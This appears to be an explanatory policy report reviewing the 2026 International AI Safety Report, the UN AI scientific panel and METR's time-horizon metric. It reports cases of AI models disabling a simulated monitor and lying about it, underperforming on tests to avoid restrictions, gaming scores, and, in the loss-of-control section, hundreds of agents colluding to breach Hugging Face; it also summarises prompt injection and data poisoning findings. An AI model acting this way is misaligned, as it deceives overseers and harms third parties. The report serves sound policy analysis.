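The effect on people's work was harder to establish. Many studies found that AI helped, but in one, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI, even though they believed it had made them faster. A government could similarly overestimate the benefits of AI if it measures them by asking its staff.

The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary errors and loss of control. Systemic risks are the effects of widespread use on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. The evidence for these risks varies greatly. Criminals already use AI for scams and fake sexual images, although nobody has good figures on how often. In one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software,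 but the report could not determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The evidence on biological weapons is mostly indirect. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. These results do not show that a novice could succeed, and the report leaves open how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still protects the public.

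Safeguards had improved but remained fallible. The second Key Update describes prompt injection, a common attack that uses specially written text to make a model ignore its restrictions. Developers' own figures show these attacks becoming less successful, yet a skilled attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The update also cites a study which found that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to plant a hidden flaw, whatever the size of the model.

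Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to safeguard. They were less than a year behind the best closed models. Researchers had tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but training on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the effect. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe using several layers of safeguards, so that a later one may catch what an earlier one misses. At least twelve companies had published plans, mostly voluntary, for managing the risks of more powerful models, more than twice as many as a year before.

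### Four scenarios and some forecasts

The 2025 edition gave officials little guidance on what to expect. The 2026 edition adds four OECD scenarios for where AI might stand in 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it would come about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs close supervision | Current methods reach their limits, or investment falls sharply | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
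| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can operate a computer but cannot robustly learn new skills | Larger models bring smaller gains, and investors become cautious | Antibiotics, with many discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s and fewer later |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month | Compute and data keep growing, and researchers find better methods | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
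| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at intellectual work, and learns on the job | AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. The report attaches no probabilities to them, and Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree on which is most likely. This limits what a finance ministry can do with the table. The best use is probably to test a plan against each scenario. For example, a training scheme for junior programmers might look sensible if progress slows but pointless if it continues.

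The first scenario, in which progress stops after 2025, is now somewhat less plausible. The UK institute's cyber tests and the scores on software benchmarks show that progress continued in 2026. It could still stop later, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

The report also contains numerical forecasts, some from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The experts surveyed saw an even chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. This now looks too cautious, since a model had already solved 31.3% of the test's hardest tier by the end of 2025, according to the AI Index. The median forecast for electricity use was that AI would consume 7.4% of the American supply by the end of 2030.

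In a separate pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, because the specialists' was already higher. Even 8% is high for an event that would leave governments so little time to react.

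Some of the report's projections contradict each other. The summary box of the chapter on future abilities has the compute for the largest models growing 125-fold by 2030, while the text a page later has it growing roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures follow from growth of five times a year, but over different periods:

5<sup>3</sup> = 125 and 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125.

Five years is the right period for a reader at the end of 2025 looking ahead to the end of 2030. An official who used the number from the box would therefore have an estimate that was too low by a factor of 25.

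The estimate of training efficiency has a similar problem. The International AI Safety Report estimates that training methods become two to six times more efficient each year. It then says that at the upper end of this range, a model of given ability would need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But a six-fold improvement each year for four years gives 6<sup>4</sup>, or about 1,300. A 10- to 100-fold reduction fits an improvement of two to three times a year. This matters for any law that regulates models above a fixed amount of compute, because the threshold could become obsolete much sooner than the report implies.

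### A narrower scope

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. The previous edition also covered environmental impact, copyright infringement and loss of privacy, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025). A footnote in the 2026 edition confirms that the report has dropped these subjects, along with bias.

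Bengio and colleagues made the change after consultation and give two main reasons. The first is that expert judgement is most valuable where the science is least settled, which is also where governments face the evidence dilemma most sharply. The second is that the UN's new scientific panel would cover the broader effects of AI on society, so another general survey would have repeated much of its work. The Bletchley declaration also supports the change, since it put particular emphasis on dangers at the frontier.

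But the same declaration also recognised human rights, fairness and privacy, and the new boundary is not very consistent. The report has a section on fraud with cloned voices, which is well documented and hardly emerging, and another on jobs. It covers energy as a possible limit on the growth of AI, since training runs in 2030 may need between 4 and 16 gigawatts, but does not cover how generating that power would affect the climate.

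The timing also left a gap, because the UN panel did not publish its preliminary report until July 2026, five months later. That report covers areas including environmental implications, human rights and democracy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). None of its seven areas has bias or copyright in its title, although the panel may deal with them under broader headings.

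The greater danger is that busy readers will mistake the selection of risks for a ranking. The International AI Safety Report warns that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe, but it gives no matching warning about the risks it leaves out. An official responsible for discrimination law might conclude that the world's experts no longer consider biased AI a serious problem, though nothing in the report supports that conclusion. The narrower scope is defensible for a specialist document, but a government will need other sources on AI for several of its responsibilities.

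### A year after the cut-off

By December 2026 the newest evidence in the report was a year old. The International AI Safety Report puts the length of programming task that AI completes with 80% success at about half an hour, doubling every seven months. If that trend held, a year of growth would multiply the figure by 2<sup>12/7</sup>, or 3.3, to about an hour and forty minutes, so quoting the half-hour figure in December 2026 would greatly understate what AI could do.

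The 2026 edition also predates the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's decision, three weeks after the report's publication, to abandon SWE-bench Verified. Both the first Key Update and the 2026 edition plot scores on that test as a sign of progress.

Government policy also changed. The report describes risk management as largely voluntary. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that the US government had asked Anthropic to restrict access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber abilities. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed the model, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. A foreign official who had only the February text would not know that the US government had begun to influence who could use a new model and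 when. The US had declined to back the report's shared assessment, but it was soon making assessments of its own. By August it had a framework for evaluating frontier models, which it chose not to publish.

### Loss of control and the July attack

Experts disagree most about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as situations in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts believe this could end in human extinction, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that people will notice and stop it in time.

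The report identifies three conditions for such an outcome. AI must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. The report concluded that current systems did not meet the first condition. They could not work alone for long enough, and they failed at important steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing an identity check to rent computing power.

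The report did find early signs. In one laboratory experiment, researchers told a model to achieve a goal "at all costs", and it switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what it had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also regularly recognised when they were being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and found ways to score well without doing the task. At the launch, Yoshua Bengio told the news site Transformer in an interview that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". But overall, the report found that such behaviour had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratories, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

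In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and had been one of the report's eighteen company reviewers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet and hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. Members of Congress demanded urgent action.

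By the report's definition, this was probably not a loss of control, because OpenAI was still running its models afterwards and METR could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. A minister who quoted the report in February as saying that current systems could not cause a loss of control would therefore still be correct in a narrow sense.

The reasons behind it are now much weaker. Hundreds of agents have attacked a real company, which is far from a rudimentary failure in a laboratory. The International AI Safety Report had called the evidence on collusion between agents limited, and the message board was a large example of it. The attack also blurs the report's third condition, which treats access to the internet and to other computers as something that people grant or withhold when they deploy a system. In July the agents obtained access that their developer had tried to withhold,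 so a sufficiently capable agent can create part of its own opportunity.

The report was better on causes. It describes how training can lead a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task, and it warns that the problem seems to grow as models become more capable. A reader who took that section seriously would have recognized the agents' motive in July, but would still have been surprised by the scale of what happened.

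Bengio's language changed greatly in these months. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, described "uncontrolled AI agents" that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Bengio called the threat unprecedented and urged governments to act. The speech was a personal appeal, not bound by the report's review or its ban on policy advice, so its tone would have differed from the report's even without the attack. But the facts in it were also new, and an official who relied on the February edition would have had no warning of them. The report of the UN panel, which Bengio co-chaired, would not have helped either, because it came out on 1 July, before the attack became public.

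## The UN scientific panel: an assessment by every region

The United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to give all its member states, including those that build no AI, a shared scientific account of the technology. The panel's forty experts published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a short brief on the Hugging Face attack in September.

The panel covers several subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped, and it gives far more attention to countries that use AI built elsewhere. But most of its figures on AI progress come from the same few sources other monitors use.

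### Forty members and two votes against

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the panel's founding rules. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends forty people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent a government or employer. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and eight members come from African countries. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

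The Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026, when the Secretary-General's list of members came up for approval, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

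The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In this view, the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) also quotes the representative as saying in the same speech that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

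Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, replied that those countries needed a fair say in how the world governs AI. Spain argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can manage alone. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, a page from the UN information office UNRIC, describes the panel as a scientific body that cannot set rules or enforce standards.

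That answers the charge of regulation, but the panel's work still touches on policy. The resolution requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Yet the *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) calls a UN-based platform a promising place for talks between AI companies, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. These are brief passages in a long report, but they come close to recommending a larger role for the UN, which hosts the panel. The American government will have another chance to object, because the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027.

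### A report in three months

The panel first met in March 2026, so its members had about three months to write the report. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online. Their findings fall into seven areas:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
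- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Discrimination, which the International AI Safety Report no longer covers, comes up under several of these headings. Copyright gets only passing mentions.

The panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. The best score on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath, the difficult mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The forecasters quoted in the International AI Safety Report had expected AI to solve 75% of the test's undergraduate-level problems by 2030.

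The panel also lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether time saved on single tasks adds up to growth across a whole economy
- what AI will do to jobs
- how much AI helps non-state groups to misuse chemistry and biology
- AI's full environmental cost, which nobody measures in a standard way
- the effects of the AI supply chain, from mining to disposal
- whether governance measures work
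- how individual use of AI adds up to changes in society

This list may be the most useful part of the report for officials, because they can use it to spot confident claims that go beyond the evidence. On growth, for example, cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises tenfold. A finance ministry that receives a single growth forecast should ask which assumptions produced it.

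The report does not cover military AI because the resolution limits the panel to civilian matters. It therefore leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological risks as far as they concern armed forces. This limit is already becoming hard to maintain. In September the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and two days later Bengio addressed the Security Council.

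The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That rule probably let forty people finish in three months, but readers cannot tell which points the members disputed, or how many disagreed. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that a panel charged with documenting disagreement has smoothed it over. The objection is largely right, because the report describes disputes among outside researchers, such as those over the growth forecasts, but none among the panel's own members.

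### Evidence from rich, English-speaking countries

The panel's most distinctive finding is that research on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings. Economic studies also concentrate on large firms and formal jobs. Policy based on these studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

The problem is clearest in language. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. Over 1,000 languages already have enough speakers online and enough data to be worth including. In Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides", errors that could be fatal in a clinic.

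Models also give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English, so a health ministry in Ethiopia can learn very little from a good result on an English safety test. Misuse can also differ by region. A scam in East Africa might involve mobile payments and a local language, which a test written in California would probably not include.

AI has still brought benefits outside rich countries, usually where people adapted it to local conditions. In India, it has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and an existing network of clinics treated those who needed it. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a tutoring version that gave hints improved them by 127%. In a later test without AI, students who had used the ordinary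 chatbot did worse than those who had never had it, though the hints reduced this harm.

According to the panel, most states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. A total of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel says that most governments of rich countries also lack the technical staff needed to check these systems. Its only source for that claim is a 2024 article, and several governments have since expanded their testing institutes, so the claim may be somewhat out of date.

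The panel does not always follow its own advice about evidence from rich countries. In the body of the report, it writes that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary gives the figure as "over 60% of jobs", changes the starting date to 1945 and leaves out the United States. A labour minister in Kenya or Bolivia who read only the summary would mistake an American figure for a global one.

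The panel also uses two studies, both from rich countries, to argue that AI affects jobs differently under different institutions. Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. But the panel doesn't give an age range for the Danish figure, so the difference may reflect the ages of the workers studied rather than their countries' institutions.

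The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary of its report in all six official UN languages on its website, but the full text only in English and French. Officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore get the summary, which contains the error about jobs, but not the passage in the full text that would correct it.

### Should AI copy the climate panel?

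The obvious model for a UN scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the two panels in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

| | Climate panel (IPCC) | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the authors | A bureau elected by governments, from names put forward mainly by governments and observer organisations | The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them |
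| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The panel's own members |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who sets the working rules | All member governments | The panel itself |

The climate panel's process has advantages. A government that has approved every line of a summary cannot easily reject it later, and a long cycle leaves time for thorough review. In the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries asked for a limited government role, with some say in the panel's administration and more influence over nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

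The main objection to such a panel is speed. If one had begun an IPCC-style cycle when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, its report would be due in late 2028 or 2029. Approval has also become harder for the IPCC as climate change has become more political, and it could be harder still for AI. The IPCC approves its summaries by consensus. Under the same rule, the United States, which voted against the AI panel and is home to most of the leading AI companies, could hold up any sentence about those companies.

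Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* before the UN had settled the panel's design. Under the detailed version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an advisory council would try to approve each report by consensus and, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The same majority could also change the wording. This would stop one or two governments from blocking a report, but a large group could still weaken it. The UN did not adopt the idea. Keeping governments out of the drafting was probably the better choice, given how fast AI changes.

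That choice allowed the panel to release a brief on the July attack on 21 September, about two months after the event. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In February, the report that Bengio chairs had found that AI did not yet have the necessary abilities.

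Part of that change comes from different definitions. The International AI Safety Report counts an event as a loss of control only if it is impossible or extremely costly to reverse. The UN panel's definition covers any case in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July attack comes much closer to the panel's definition, so officials comparing the two documents should check the definitions before concluding that the experts have changed their minds.

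The panel can publish briefs faster than annual reports, but Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, and the panel issued this one in an "advance unedited" version. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. This criticism is only partly fair. In its announcement, the panel calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but then describes the way companies train agents as the graver concern. A regulator deciding whether to penalise a company would need more detail about the cybersecurity failures.

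The AI panel could still adopt some of the IPCC's more ordinary practices, such as publishing its rules. At the appointment vote in February, Britain urged the members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

They also want the panel to publish its members' financial and professional interests. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. In its press release of 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called its members independent of any company, yet Oweke counts four whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged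 in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing the declarations would let outsiders judge such claims.

### Two figures and where they came from

The panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Its source is the 2026 AI Index, which took the figures from Epoch AI, the only one of the three organisations that counted the models itself.

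A foreign ministry may care more about the trend than the figure. The 59 American models are 55% of the total, and the 35 Chinese models are 33%. In the 2024 chart that the International AI Safety Report reprinted, the shares were 64.5% and 24.2%. China seems to have gained considerably in a year, though the size of the shift could change if a few decisions about which models are notable had gone differently.

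The other figure concerns computing power. According to the body of the report, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest *known* AI clusters (groups of linked computers that work together), and China has 15%. The panel takes these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim. The executive summary omits the word "known" and refers to the world's top 500. A chart caption makes a broader claim, that the United States has close to 75% of *global* AI computing capacity.

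These are three different claims. The first leaves out clusters that their owners keep secret, and the first two both leave out smaller data centres. The caption's evidence for the global figure is that a few American companies spend about three times as much on infrastructure as the rest of the world combined. But those companies also build data centres abroad, so their spending does not show where the computers are. Officials should quote the version in the body of the report, which includes the word "known".

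The panel relies on Epoch AI for much more than the count of models. Four of the panel's six figures plot data, and three of those come from Epoch AI. One of the three also uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. The reference list makes the evidence look broader than it is, because it lists the AI Index, the International AI Safety Report and METR's study of task length twice each, under different numbers.

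The reports also share people. Bengio leads both bodies, and the panel cites the International AI Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and for the point that safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, so the two reports are partly one source for these arguments. The estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for AI also comes from a paper co-written by a panel member, Anna Korhonen. Experts can properly cite their own work or their field's, but the panel's report does not confirm the earlier report's claims by citing them.

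The UN panel does not mark company evidence with asterisks, as the International AI Safety Report does, so this evidence is also harder to spot. For example, the panel reports that success on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. It gives no reference beside the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.

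When the report came out, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, said that its findings on inequality were now "independently verified". That overstates the panel's work, which was to assess existing research. It did not recount the models or measure the clusters. The agreement of forty experts from many countries suggests that they saw no obvious reason to reject the figures. But an official who wants confirmation needs a second measurement, such as a government institute's own test of the same ability, rather than another report that cites Epoch AI.

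## METR's time horizon: one number for AI progress

METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs its own tests of AI models. Its best-known result is a chart of the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. METR calls this length a model's time horizon. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel both use it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from Bengio and the American senator Bernie Sanders.

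Most people find a number of hours easier to grasp than a benchmark score, so the time horizon suits a briefing, but it is also easy to misread. Outside reanalyses of METR's data have largely confirmed the rapid growth, but the figure for a single model can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### How METR produces the figure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Most involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score all of them.

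| Time a person needs | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a small program) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data from one format to another |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster |

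METR first hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them doing the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

The researchers then had each model attempt the same tasks about eight times each, using software that let it run commands and use tools. They counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, they set the pass mark at the human level.

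Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the last step is to fit a falling curve to each model's results. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two changes the exponent as much as going from one hour to two.

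METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. A forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's 80% horizon for the model as 25 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so β × ln(137/25) must equal ln 4. This makes β about 0.81, which, with the 50% horizon, determines the rest of the curve.

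| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The top row is only inferred from the curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Two headlines from one model

In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but their doubling times were almost the same, at 204 and 207 days. The choice between them therefore greatly affects claims about what AI can do now, but has little effect on claims about how fast it is improving.

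The difference between the 50% and 80% versions caused confusion in late 2025. The International AI Safety Report's figure of half an hour for coding tasks comes from the 80% version. At about the same time, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, opens with that figure. A minister could have heard that AI managed half-hour tasks or that it managed tasks of nearly five hours, and either figure would have been correct.

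The better version depends on the use. A department whose staff will check every result can work with the 50% time horizon, while a service that acts on results unchecked needs a success rate well above 80%. Someone planning against cyberattacks might want the time horizon for a success rate below 50%, because an attacker can keep trying.

However, repeated attempts help less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent, a model would always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks. In METR's data, it does so on 83%. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks a model can do at all.

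### From two seconds to a working week

The earliest model in the study, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days over those six years (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days), which is often quoted as "seven months".

METR has changed the measurement several times since. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and called the result Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It also dropped or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of them. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new set, using testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute.

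In March, METR then corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, as METR explained in a note that month.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

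| Model | METR's figure dates from | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | – |

The interval for Opus 4.5 comes from *The Autonomous Frontier*, an online book from Zero Shot Press, and the figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The news reports on GPT-6 Astra do not give the success rate, but it is presumably 50%, METR's usual headline measure.

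METR's list leaves out some models because METR tests only what it has time for. A single evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, partly because people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. In the summer of 2026, METR still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A model missing from the chart may therefore be better than any on it.

### "Four to seven months"

The UN panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months. The range probably reflects different periods rather than a margin of error. Time Horizon 1.1 gives a doubling time of 196 days (about six and a half months) for all models since 2019 and 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023.

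The range is wider than it sounds, since the horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. Starting from half an hour:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | 4 hours | 32 hours |

The 50% figures are the best check on which growth rate was closer to what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. A year of growth would take that to about 16 hours at the slower rate and 39 hours at the faster one. A working week is about 40 hours, so the faster rate was much closer.

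The November news reports give no value for the 80% horizon, which is the version the half-hour figure refers to. If it is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours. The gap may have grown, since it has widened for some recent models. If it were tenfold, the 80% horizon would be four hours. All these estimates are well above the 1.6 hours that an official would have calculated using the seven-month doubling time in the International AI Safety Report.

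Even people close to the data expected slower progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave only a one in five chance that it would pass about 40. By early March she called these forecasts much too conservative. Kwa and colleagues had extended their original trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon were 40 hours at the end of 2026, it would need just over two more doublings to reach 167, which would take until about the summer of 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, or until early 2028 at seven.

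Such projections assume that the trend continues, and the trend is hard to measure over short periods. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. A forum analysis, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. The drop from 4.3 months to 3.6 is smaller than the gap between those two estimates for 2024, and METR changed the tasks in between, so the drop is weak evidence that progress has sped up again.

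The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's time estimates are too low for the easier problems, because the estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code.

### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks the model can't complete, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Its longest task takes a person about 30 hours, and most of the tasks used in the original calculation take eight hours or less. METR wrote in its February progress report that it had to build much longer tasks.

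The shortage made the confidence intervals very wide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper limit of 66 hours is over twelve times the lower limit of 5.3 hours. That is a span of about 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months. From the interval alone, a reader could not tell whether the model was on the trend or a year ahead of it.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than this suggests. If the long tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too high, but the models' ranking and the growth rate may change little. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. Cotra likewise did not take the 12 hours literally, but regarded the result as evidence of faster progress than expected.

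In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then published no new time horizons until November, so governments had no new figure from the chart in the months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the US government began to influence the release of new models.

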